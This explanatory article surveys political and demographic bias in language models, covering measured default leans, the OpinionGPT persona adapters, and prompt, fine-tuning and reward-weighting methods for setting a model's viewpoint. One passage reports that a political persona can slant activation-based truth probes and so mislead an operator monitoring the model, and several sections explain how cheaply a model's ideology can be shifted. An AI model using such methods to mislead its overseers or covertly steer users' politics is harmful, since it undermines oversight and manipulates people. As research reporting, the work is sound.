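# Demographic and Political Personas in Language Models: Explicit Bias as a Controllable Feature

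## What does it mean to make a language model's bias explicit and adjustable?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text in reply to text. Whoever sets one up can have it answer as a conservative, a German, a teenager or a woman. Setting a model to answer as a given person or group is called persona conditioning. It can be done through instructions, further training, or changes to the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while it writes. Persona conditioning lets a person choose the model's slant.

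"Explicit bias" here means a lean that whoever sets up the model has named and chosen. Psychologists use the term for prejudice that a person states openly, in contrast to implicit bias, which a person may not notice or admit. A model set to write as a Swedish Social Democrat has an explicit bias in the first sense but may express no prejudice.

### Who controls what

Developers such as OpenAI and Google build a language model in stages. They first train a network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, slightly correcting its weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the network, after each error. This produces a base model, which continues any text it receives in the voice that text suggests. They then train the base model on examples of requests and good responses, and usually on ratings of its answers too. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which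 follows instructions and has the even, helpful manner most people know.

Most people use the model through a service. The company or person that builds the service, called the operator, writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message. The user normally never sees it.

OpenAI ranks these parties in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The developer's instructions come first, then the operator's, then the user's. (The Model Spec calls the developer the "platform" and the operator the "developer".) Most of the guidelines are defaults, which operators and users can override within limits that OpenAI sets. The ranking matters much less for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, because an operator can retrain it.

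### Three things called bias

People who call a model biased may mean different faults. One is a lean in opinions, where the model's answers favour one side across many questions. Another is a stereotype about a group, for example when every pensioner in a model's stories is lonely and confused by telephones. The third is unequal performance or treatment, where the model does a job worse for one group, or on one group's material, than for another.

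A model can have one fault without the others, so a test for one tells you little about the rest. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured two of them separately. Closed models' opinions scored as markedly more culturally progressive than those of open-weight models. In a sorting task, the models correctly recognised 19.2% of "Far Left" content and 2.0% of "Far Right" content. Both rates are low, but the gap between them is a bias in performance that a questionnaire about the models' opinions would not have revealed.

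It also matters whether a group is the speaker, subject or audience of a text. A model can write *as* a pensioner in a letter to a newspaper about bus fares, *about* pensioners in a report on who rides the bus, or *to* pensioners in a leaflet explaining a new ticket. Persona conditioning sets the speaker, but it can also affect how the model writes about or to a group. For example, a model conditioned to write as a young man might write about pensioners with contempt, or give a curter answer to a pensioner who asks for help.

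### The lean that is already there

A model's default lean is the set of opinions it tends to express when no one has set a persona, and researchers have been measuring it for years. Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, and most tests placed most of the models left of centre. Five base models did not show this lean, but this is weak evidence that instruction tuning causes it, because the base models' answers were very incoherent.

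Questionnaires are also an unusual way to use a chatbot. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) instead builds its test from real requests for writing help, combining thousands of templates such as "write a blog about" with 212 political issues. It counts a model as having a stance when at least half of its texts on a neutrally worded issue take the same position. All eight models tested, in November 2024, had a stance on at least 70% of the issues. The paper distinguishes issue bias, a steady stance on one issue, from political bias, which can be measured only with outside data on what parties or voters think. On 17 of the 20 issues with such data for the United States, the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters.

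Two tests from 2026 bring this up to date, and at first sight they contradict each other.

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put 30 political questions to six models and capped each answer at 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The shares in the table come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model versions come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

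| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The other test was tied to Sweden's parliamentary election that September. Chalmers University of Technology summarized the result in *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026); the exception was Grok. The underlying paper, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), combined 107 policy propositions, most of them from the online quizzes that match Swedish voters to parties, with 77 writing tasks adapted from IssueBench. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative wording. Six models produced 148,302 texts in Swedish.

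Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scored each text from +2 (only arguments for the proposition) through 0 (balanced) to −2 (only arguments against). A model's position on an issue is its average score across the neutrally worded tasks. For example, on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against, for an average of −0.459. The other five models averaged +0.827. Bruinsma and colleagues had not yet finished checking the automatic scores against human ones.

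They then compared each model with the eight parties in parliament by averaging the gap between their positions on 97 issues. The quizzes code each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2. The Social Democrats, a centre-left party, were nearest to all six models, but the margins were tiny. Grok was almost exactly as close to the Moderates, the main party of the right, as to the Social Democrats. No difference between parties remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

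### Why the two tests disagree

Different model versions explain only part of the difference between the two tests' results, because DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 were in both. The *Post* counted 70% of DeepSeek's answers as left-only. In the Swedish test, DeepSeek's average gap was 1.45 from the Social Democrats and 1.60 from the Moderates, out of a possible 4.

How biased a model appears depends partly on which country's politics it is measured against. GPT-5.5's answers to the *Post* favoured higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, which count as left-wing positions in the United States. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that Sweden as a whole is further left on taxation and welfare, so the same answers can be nearer the middle there. In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues ran several widely used models through a candidate quiz from the 2022 election and found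 them at or left of the centre, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026).

The Swedish scoring also pulls models' scores toward the middle for reasons that have little to do with moderate views. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score zero on every issue. Every party position is 1 or 2 points from zero, so that model's average gap to each party would be between 1 and 2. All 48 reported gaps are in this range, from 1.45 to 1.92. GPT is close to this case because it wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues.

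The other models have a different problem, which is that they tended to argue for whatever the prompt proposed. No model wrote mostly against any neutrally worded proposition. The five models other than Grok favoured both a third legal gender (+0.827) and the repeal of Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.789), although these proposals come from opposite camps. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which leaves little room to argue against it. Bruinsma and colleagues accept that the wording may explain the lack of opposition. A model that supports left-wing and right-wing proposals alike will not end up much closer to one party than another, whatever lean it might show on a fairer question.

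The *Post*'s method, by contrast, probably overstates bias. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, reran the experiment and removed its constraints one at a time. With the original instructions, GPT-5.5's left-only share was close to the published 80%. It fell to 62% without the 30-word limit, and to 34% without any system prompt, which had also included instructions to use ninth-grade language and not to give "the essay" a title. The last step removed questions where one answer was a fringe view, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, by keeping only those on which at least 30% of each party's supporters take their own side's position. The share then fell to 15.8%. Claude Opus 4.8's share fell from 38% to zero over the same steps.

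Most of the one-sidedness was an artefact, but some lean remained. The replication also had two stronger models judge which way each answer tilted overall. They rated 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers to the mainstream questions as at least somewhat left of centre, though only 10.5% as solidly so, and 81.1% of Claude's as even-handed. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, a Stanford study, collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans on the output of 24 models. The respondents, including many of the Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning.

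Most current models seem to lean mildly left by American standards by default, though how strong the lean appears depends heavily on what one asks for. Grok is a partial exception. It took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights in the *Post*'s test, and in the Swedish test it differed most from the other models on gender, migration and crime. Because Grok's positions match Elon Musk's public views, The Decoder infers that someone adjusted the model on purpose. That evidence is circumstantial, but Grok differed from the other models on gender in both tests, which used very different methods.

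### Suppress the lean, or name it

A developer that knows its model leans politically can try to remove the lean. Developers face political pressure to do so. President Trump has signed an order requiring that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and Google says it designs Gemini not to favour any ideology. Suppressing the lean works up to a point. In the Stanford study, readers saw less slant when the models were instructed to be neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using them.

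But a model can present both sides and still favor the same one every time, as GPT-5.5 often did in the replication. It is also not obvious what neutral should mean. Gemini, the most balanced model in the *Post*'s test, was the only one to offer an argument for conquering new territory, and a reader could fairly call that either scrupulous or absurd. Bruinsma and colleagues note that different meanings of neutrality sometimes conflict, and that removing political judgement entirely is not feasible and not necessarily desirable.

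The alternative is to state the model's lean and let someone choose it. The Swedish results suggest that a prompt can override the default lean, since the models mostly argued whichever side the prompt requested. Some observers of the *Post*'s test wanted companies to at least disclose the lean. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan, asked for clarity about the companies' value systems. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by the political scientist Andrew Hall, describes two possible outcomes, in which either models compete by offering different, informed political views or a few billionaires control the media system.

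A company can limit bias in its own products and still let others adjust it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Operators who build on the same models have more room to choose a slant.

A model may not show the slant its developer intended. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles". The *Post* scored half of Arya's answers as left-only and 3% as right-only, so people who chose it for its politics often got the lean they were trying to avoid. OpinionGPT, a research model that answers as any of eleven groups, was an attempt to instill the chosen lean through training.

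## How was OpinionGPT trained to answer as eleven different groups?

*OpinionGPT* (Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2023) describes a web demo that answers the same question several times, each time as a member of a different group. The eleven groups are Americans, Germans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, men, women, teenagers, people over 30, old people, liberals and conservatives. The researchers wanted to show how the people who write a model's training data shape its answers, so they left the biases in and labelled them.

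The OpinionGPT paper has two versions. In the first, a single model with 7 billion weights answered as all eleven groups. The second, published at NAACL 2024, a conference on language technology, used a newer model with 13 billion weights and trained a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) for each group. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The two versions disagree on some points, including which group writes most negatively about others.

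### From Reddit threads to training pairs

Haller and colleagues needed pairs of instructions and responses, and they needed to know what kind of person had written each response. They found both on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of forums with their own topics, rules and moderators. Some forums are for asking questions of one kind of person. In AskAGerman, for example, anyone may ask a question, but only Germans are supposed to answer.

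The researchers found 91 forums of this type and picked 13 by hand. Nine of the groups have one forum each, such as AskConservatives or AskOldPeople. The teenage group draws on AskTeenGirls and AskTeenBoys, and the over-30 group on AskMenOver30 and AskWomenOver30. Group membership is self-reported. *HU-Forschende schaffen „OpinionGPT“ zur Untersuchung von Voreingenommenheiten in KI-Sprachmodellen*, a university press release republished by the Berlin science park Adlershof, describes the writers as people who count themselves as part of the group.

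Each training pair used a post's title as the instruction and one of its most upvoted direct replies as the response, so one post could produce several pairs. For example, if someone asked Germans why they open their windows in winter and three replies had enough upvotes to be included, the model was trained on the same question with three different answers.

Haller and colleagues then filtered the pairs:

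- They dropped posts that had no upvotes or that someone had later deleted.
- They dropped replies that quoted other comments, because these make little sense outside their thread.
- They dropped posts and replies of more than 80 words, so that the model would learn to answer briefly and directly.
- In the NAACL version, they also screened out users who were active in several related forums. Someone who answers in both AskALiberal and AskConservatives gives a confusing signal about either.
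- From what was left they took the most upvoted replies, aiming for 20,000 pairs per group. The first version had aimed for 25,000.

Some of these filters probably changed the opinions in the data as well as its quality. The 80-word limit favours one-sided assertions, because weighing two sides takes more words. Screening out people who post in related forums removes some who have ties to both groups, which would make the groups look further apart than they are. The data are also dated, since the Reddit archive ends in December 2022.

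### From one retrained model to eleven adapters

In the first version, Haller and colleagues used full fine-tuning, which can change every weight of the model, in this case Meta's original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. All eleven groups shared those weights, so the prompt had to indicate which group should answer. The researchers tried several prompts and chose a very plain one that gives the name of the forum before the question and again before the answer. During training, the model learns to associate each name with a style of reply, and including the name in a prompt afterwards produces that style.

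They hoped the forum's name would keep the model from falling back on what it had learned before fine-tuning, but the name could also encourage this. "AskConservatives" contains the word "conservative", and a model trained on much of the web already has some idea of how conservatives talk. One could test how much the fine-tuning contributes by giving the conservative model a different forum's name and seeing which group's opinions it produces.

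The NAACL version replaced the shared weights with adapters. A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, which are large grids of numbers. A layer of the model takes in a list of numbers, x, and multiplies it by a matrix W to produce its output. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving W exactly as it is and training a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

A and B are both thin matrices. If x is a list of 4,096 numbers, A reduces it to 8 numbers, and B expands those 8 back to 4,096. The layer adds this correction, in practice scaled by a constant, to the output of W. The 8 is called the rank, and it limits how complicated the correction can be. B starts out filled with zeros, so BA is zero at first and the model behaves as it would without the correction. Training adjusts only A and B.

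The full matrix W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. A and B together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 256 times fewer. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same width and rank in its example. Haller and colleagues do not give the rank of their adapters, so we can't calculate the exact reduction for OpinionGPT.

Adapters save a lot of storage when one model needs many versions. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, would take up about 354 gigabytes as one model plus 100 adapters, compared with about 35 terabytes as 100 full copies. To switch versions, an operator subtracts BA from the weights and adds the product of a different pair. The operator can also keep the adapters separate from the model. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, notes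 that one server can then hold many adapters in memory and generate text with them at the same time. This suits a web page that shows a liberal's answer next to a conservative's.

Haller and colleagues preferred adapters on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to full fine-tuning of the smaller model. In their first version, they had tried adapters and judged that full fine-tuning captured the biases better. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the later comparison also changed the size and generation of the model. Thinking Machines found that adapters do as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, and 20,000 replies of at most 80 words is a small dataset. The adapters therefore probably did little to reduce OpinionGPT's quality, and most of the improvement probably came from the better base model. Adapters also make a larger model easier to train.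 Hu and colleagues used them to cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

The first trial may have been disappointing because the adapters were attached to too few layers or the learning rate (the size of each training step) was too low. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews earlier work in which adapters on LLaMA 7B fell short of full fine-tuning when attached to only two kinds of matrix, but matched it when attached to every linear layer. Thinking Machines found that adapters need a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does. Haller and colleagues mostly chose between variants by reading answers to a list of questions they had written themselves. That is reasonable for building a demo, but it does not reliably detect small differences.

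### One question, many voices

The first version of the paper prints every group's full answer to whether they believe in stricter gun laws. The "liberal" answer calls for a national registry of guns and their owners, a waiting period and a cap on how many guns one person may own. The "conservative" answer is no, on the grounds that disarming people brings more crime and that gun laws precede genocides.

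The other groups are harder to tell apart. The "American" answer is that there should be tighter rules on who can have a gun and that law-abiding citizens don't need an AK-47. The "German" answer is that laws should be stricter for everyone outside the army and police, and nothing in it is recognisably German. The "Middle East" answer is that it depends on whether a culture is tribal or individualistic. The "old people" answer opposes stricter gun laws but supports more thorough background checks, which most people would count as a stricter gun law.

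Several answers give the speaker traits that the user did not select. The "Latin America" speaker says he or she is a leftist. The "women" speaker is a gun owner and a progressive Democrat who dislikes American gun culture. The "men" and "people over 30" answers open with the same sentence, that guns are a matter of states' rights, which makes sense mainly for an American.

In the NAACL version, the "women" model gives an answer as an Australian. Its answers reflect more than what women have in common, because every reply in AskWomen comes from someone whose nationality, age and political views also affect what she writes. The training label records only that she is a woman. When the model writes a reply, it has to sound like a particular person, so it fills in the other traits from the kinds of people who posted in that forum, sometimes making that person Australian.

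Separate adapters cannot fix this, because the Australian's replies were already in the women's data. The adapters do remove one source of mixing, since conservatives' replies no longer alter the weights used to write as a German. Screening out users of related forums would not have excluded the Australian either, because none of the 13 forums is for Australians. Haller and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which they call leakage, and say the model may be mixing the groups during training.

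### What the BOLD test found

To look beyond individual answers, Haller and colleagues tested what OpinionGPT writes about other groups when it answers as each group. They used BOLD (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021), a set of 23,679 sentence openings from English Wikipedia about professions, gender, race, religion and political ideology. Each opening is six to nine words long and ends just after mentioning a person or an idea, as in "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the". The model completes the sentence, and software scores the result.

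For political and religious topics, the score was sentiment, which is how positive or negative the wording is. For race and gender, it was regard, a measure of how a text makes its subject look, from *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019). A sentence about a kind man who died alone has negative sentiment but shows positive regard for him. A sentence saying that a woman is a pimp and her friend is happy has positive sentiment but shows negative regard for the woman. Sheng and colleagues had people label 302 sentences and trained a classifier on 212 of them. The classifier was right a little under 80% of the time on a test set of only 30 sentences.

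The table gives the first version's results, as the percentage of completions that showed negative regard for the people they described.

| Group the model wrote as | Men | Women | African Americans | Asian Americans | European Americans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American | 13.9 | 9.1 | 15.4 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| German | 13.6 | 8.4 | 16.3 | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| Middle East | 11.5 | 6.8 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
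| Latin America | 12.8 | 8.4 | 14.8 | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Men | 13.6 | 8.1 | 15.8 | 12.3 | 12.9 |
| Women | 15.9 | 7.6 | 15.9 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Liberal | 27.6 | 14.8 | 22.6 | 17.3 | 20.4 |
| Conservative | 32.3 | 19.8 | 24.5 | 18.5 | 23.9 |
| Teenagers | 12.0 | 9.3 | 16.7 | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| People over 30 | 14.6 | 7.4 | 15.5 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| Old people | 9.8 | 7.0 | 14.5 | 10.5 | 10.6 |

"Conservative" has the highest share in every column. In the NAACL version, however, the "liberal" adapter had the highest share of negative regard for four of the five groups. It also had the second-highest share of negative sentiment towards liberalism itself, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. The researchers changed the base model, the training method and the data selection between the two versions, while conservatives and liberals on Reddit presumably changed little. The ranking therefore partly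 reflects how the researchers built the system.

Haller and colleagues give no error margins, but one can estimate them from the number of prompts. If two groups have shares p₁ and p₂, each from n completions, the 95% margin on the difference is roughly

1.96 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

BOLD has 1,854 prompts about African Americans. On these, "conservative" exceeded "liberal" by 1.9 percentage points in the first version, with a margin of 2.7, so the difference could easily be chance. The same goes for Asian Americans, with 861 prompts, a difference of 1.2 points and a margin of 3.6. For European Americans there are 4,839 prompts, and the difference of 3.5 points is well outside its margin of 1.7. (These margins treat the two sets of completions as independent. Both groups completed the same sentences, so the true margins are probably a little smaller.)

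The results on ideologies and religions are much weaker, because BOLD has few prompts for them. On the 88 prompts about capitalism, the first version's lowest share of negative completions was 25.0% (22 texts), for "conservative", and its highest was 35.2% (31 texts), for "men". The margin of error on that difference is 13.5 points, so even the widest gap among the eleven groups is compatible with no difference. Liberalism has 92 prompts, so one text moves a share by more than a percentage point. The first version also reported, again as a surprise, that "conservative" was the most negative about Christianity. Its share was 23.4%, against 22.8% for people over 30, a gap of a few texts at most.

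In the table, both political groups wrote much more negatively about everyone than the other nine did, and the gap is far too large to be chance. "Conservative" had 24.5% negative regard for African Americans, against 15.4% for "American", with a margin of error of only 2.6 points on the difference. "Conservative" was almost equally negative about European Americans, so I would not read this as hostility to the groups described. A more likely explanation is that people go to AskALiberal and AskConservatives to argue about politics, and a model trained on arguments writes critically even about an actor or a musician.

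Sheng and colleagues define bias as a difference in regard between groups, which means comparing columns within one row. Completions from the "American" model showed negative regard for African Americans 4.1 points more often than for European Americans, with a margin of 1.9. The gap for the "conservative" model was 0.6 points, with a margin of 2.3. The "conservative" model had the most negative completions of the eleven, but by this definition it was the least biased on this comparison.

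The regard classifier and the BOLD prompts both have limits. Dhamala and colleagues measured regard only for men, women, African Americans and European Americans, because the classifier's training data included few other groups. Haller and colleagues applied it to Asian Americans as well. All the gender prompts in BOLD are about actors. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that BOLD is only in English and relies heavily on Wikipedia, which may introduce biases. Completing encyclopedia sentences is also an odd test for OpinionGPT, which was trained on Reddit questions and answers.

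### Whose opinions did the adapters learn?

The adapter labelled "German" could have learned the opinions of Germans, of Germans who use Reddit, or the opinions in replies that do well in AskAGerman. Haller and colleagues write in the paper that the model's "Americans" are better understood as Americans who post on the particular forum used for training. The demo's web page, Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *OpinionGPT*, is less careful. It describes the model as tuned on texts "written only by persons of each respective bias", which suggests that the "German" adapter represents Germans in general.

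Even that is too broad, because selecting replies by upvotes can favor the majority view. If 70 of a forum's 100 voters hold one view and 30 hold the other, and everyone upvotes replies they agree with and downvotes the rest, a reply for the majority view scores +40 and an equally good reply for the minority view scores −40. Keeping only the top replies can then remove a view that 30% of the forum holds. Real voters are less mechanical, and they also reward jokes and good stories. Reddit doesn't limit voting to members of the group, so outsiders help decide which German answers rank highest.

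The effect of selecting popular replies depends on the size of the forum. Haller and colleagues wanted the same number of pairs for every group, so they could take only the most popular replies from a huge forum but had to accept less popular ones from a small forum. The selection also matters more for gun laws than for favourite foods, because few people downvote someone's taste in food.

The printed answers fit the narrow reading best. In the first version, "men" and "women" both considered socialism a viable economic system, while the American, German, Latin American and Middle Eastern speakers all said no. Almost everyone in those four regions is a man or a woman, so the answers are hard to read as the views of whole populations and make more sense as the views of people whose posts do well in AskMen and AskWomen. Chance also plays a part, because each answer is a single reply. For example,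 "Latin America" named basketball as its favourite sport, and "teenager" named water polo.

A better test would be to train a second adapter on randomly chosen replies from the same forum. If its answers expressed more mixed opinions than the original's, the upvotes would explain the difference. Telling Germans on Reddit apart from Germans in general would take survey data, which neither BOLD nor the printed answers can replace.

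The Decoder's *OpinionGPT demonstrates the impact of training data on AI bias* objected in 2023 that the experiment encourages the biases it studies, because there is no "the American" who favours stricter gun laws. Haller and colleagues, who kept the model private, say they want to foster understanding and do not endorse any of the biases. The objection still applies to the labels, because a visitor who selects "old people" sees one confident answer, with no sign of how many old people would disagree.

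As a remedy, the researchers proposed finer groups, so that a user could ask for a conservative German or a liberal one. Their data make this difficult because AskAGerman does not record how its members vote. Adding the "German" and "conservative" corrections to the same weights would be easy, but the conservative data come from a forum where much of the argument is about American politics. The combined model might well answer as a German with American conservative views, such as support for the Second Amendment.

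## What are the ways to set a model's viewpoint?

OpinionGPT got its viewpoints through training. An operator can also write a persona into the system prompt, reward different answers during training, or alter the model's activations while it generates text. These methods differ greatly in who can use them and how easily a user could detect them.

### A persona in the system prompt

The easiest way to give a model a viewpoint is to ask for one in the prompt. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) used the instruction "Respond as an American conservative Republican."

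A longer description can be a profile, which adds facts such as age, region and occupation, or a full biography, which adds a life story. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) describes an attempt to reconstruct how people voted from sociodemographic profiles alone. Extra detail specifies traits that the model would otherwise fill in. OpinionGPT's "women" adapter, for example, answered as an Australian. A prompt for a retired bus driver in Ohio who votes Republican and lives on a union pension leaves fewer traits unspecified than "a conservative" does, but the answers are harder to check because hardly any survey has enough such people to compare them with.

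A persona prompt changes a model's activations without changing its weights. The model processes the prompt together with the user's question and computes its reply from the resulting activations. Kozlowski and colleagues measured this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model Meta released in 2024. They recorded its activations for 9,493 common words under four conditions: no system prompt, a "helpful AI assistant" prompt, a liberal persona and a conservative persona. They also built 33 axes from pairs of opposite words, such as liberal–conservative and good–bad, and calculated where each word fell on each axis.

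A six-word prompt changed the model's associations between words, not just its choice of phrases. With no system prompt, a word's place on the liberal–conservative axis was almost unrelated to its place on the good–bad axis (a correlation of 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer to "liberal" were also nearer to "good" (0.75), and under the conservative persona, words nearer to "conservative" were nearer to "good" (0.79). Seven other models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, changed in much the same way. The changes also resembled the differences between simple word models trained on liberal and on conservative text (an average correlation of 0.64).

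Giving a model a political persona can mislead an operator who monitors its activations. Kozlowski and colleagues trained classifiers on uncontroversial statements, with no persona, to predict from the activations whether a statement was true. When they applied the classifiers to controversial statements under a political persona, the truth ratings became politically slanted.

Anyone who can write a prompt can use this method. Operators put the persona in the system prompt, and users can put one in an ordinary message, within the limits that the developer and the operator set. The persona adds a few words for the model to process with each request. Deleting it and starting a new conversation undoes the effect.

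The main weakness of prompting is that words have no fixed scale. "Moderately conservative" presumably lands somewhere between "centrist" and "conservative", but an operator has to measure the model's answers to find out where. Prompting may also fail to change some opinions. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that prompting changed models' stances on some issues, but no prompting technique changed them on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians.

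### Fine-tuning on answers with a chosen lean

Fine-tuning, as with OpinionGPT's adapters, builds a viewpoint into the weights, so the model needs no persona prompt afterwards. OpinionGPT aimed for 20,000 training pairs per group, but a model can switch political sides after far fewer. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, say that "two to three dozen instruction pairs" are enough. Their appendix suggests that this estimate is, if anything, too high. They trained a left-leaning Llama on 16 pairs and a right-leaning one on 33. They don't state how many pairs they used to train left- and right-leaning versions of GPT-3.5, but it was presumably fewer, since they had enlarged the Llama sets to make up for that model's small size.

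Each pair was short, with a system prompt, a question and an answer of one or two sentences. Together, the pairs covered the 12 factors of a psychological scale of social and economic conservatism. Training went through the Llama pairs 20 times.

Wachter and colleagues then gave each model 105 political statements, 105 times each. They used another model to sort the free-text replies into four degrees of agreement or a refusal to take a side. The table shows how often the models took no side.

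| Model | Before fine-tuning | Left version | Right version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

The most striking change was in how often the models answered. When they did answer, the left and right versions separated as intended, with the original models in between. A model trained on much of the web has already seen liberal and conservative arguments about taxes, so a few dozen examples only need to teach it which ones to use and not to hedge.

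The test statements draw on the same psychological framework as the training pairs, so this result provides little evidence about subjects outside that framework. Both models are also very weak by the standards of late 2026.

Preparing thousands of examples may be worthwhile when the operator wants a more exact position than "left" or "right". In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tried to produce five American positions: progressive left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative right. They collected statements by members of Congress and other politicians and sorted the politicians by which bills they had sponsored together. GPT-4o then turned the statements into between 2,093 and 6,843 question-and-answer pairs per position. The researchers also added exercises such as filling gaps in party manifestos and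 ranking statements by how well they fit a position.

*Demographic and Political Personas in Language Models* compares three ways to set a model's viewpoint, using models with 2.7 to 8 billion weights: a prompt naming the position, fine-tuning, and both together. On the Political Compass, a questionnaire whose scales run from −10 to 10, prompts alone put the progressive-left persona 2.44 points to the left of the centre. Fine-tuning widened the gap to 7.38 points.

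Neighbouring positions were much harder to tell apart. On the economic scale, the gap between the progressive left and the left wing grew only from 0.74 to 1.03 points with fine-tuning, and the gap between the two right-wing positions from 0.44 to 1.88. Even then, neither gap was statistically significant.

Paschalides and colleagues also had the models decide which of 1,000 bills they would co-sponsor, and compared the resulting ideology scores with those of real members of Congress. With three models and five positions, each method produced 15 scores. The number within the normal range for real members of the same position was 8 with prompting, 13 with fine-tuning, and 12 with both. So naming the position in the prompt added little once a model had been fine-tuned.

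However, Paschalides and colleagues tested prompts on base models. An instruction-tuned model would probably respond better to the same prompt, so the comparison likely overstates how much fine-tuning adds.

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service. Paschalides and colleagues used adapters on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Wachter and colleagues paid OpenAI less than $10. Most of the cost is in finding or writing good examples. Operators can choose those examples as precisely as they like, but each new position takes another training run.

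An operator can undo fine-tuning by detaching the adapter or going back to the original weights. Someone who has only the fully retrained weights can't do either. Training that model on opposing answers would change it again without restoring the original.

### Changing the reward and training on what it prefers

Ordinary fine-tuning requires new answers for every viewpoint. An alternative is to generate one pool of varied answers and change the reward used to select among them. The reward is a number that is higher for better answers.

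In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the document into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. To set the starting weights, they had the model rank answers with the constitution as a guide, then fitted weights to predict its rankings.

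Two of the criteria measure how far an answer develops conservative arguments, C, and liberal arguments, L. A single parameter, β, raises the weight of the first and lowers the weight of the second by the same amount:

new reward = old reward + (βσ/2) × (C − L)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the old reward across the pool of political answers, so β is on the same scale as ordinary differences in quality.

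Suppose, using invented numbers, that answer A has an old reward of 5.0, with C = 1 and L = 4, while answer B has 4.6, with C = 3 and L = 1. At β = 0, A has the higher reward. If β is large enough that βσ/2 = 0.1, A's reward falls to 5.0 + 0.1 × (1 − 4) = 4.7, and B's rises to 4.6 + 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 4.8. B then goes into the training set instead of A, and the same happens for many other questions where the two sides were close.

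Gaebler and colleagues used 2,000 questions on 25 American political topics, with left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral wordings. For each value of β, they picked the highest-scoring answer to each training question and fine-tuned the model on those answers. The questions, the pool of answers and the training procedure stayed the same, so only β could explain a difference between the resulting models.

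Gaebler and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Another model rated whether each answer would appeal more to liberal or conservative Americans, and by this measure all three models became steadily more conservative as β rose. The shift also appeared on political topics left out of training. Changing β moved the models across a range about as wide as the range spanned by existing open and closed models, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of that range.

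Side effects were small. Changing β barely affected how harmful the models' answers to dangerous requests were. Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following were broadly stable across settings, though some fine-tuned models scored below the original models. When Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on helpfulness instead, some models became more liberal, particularly Gemma under a strongly conservative setting, so the political weight is not fully independent of the others.

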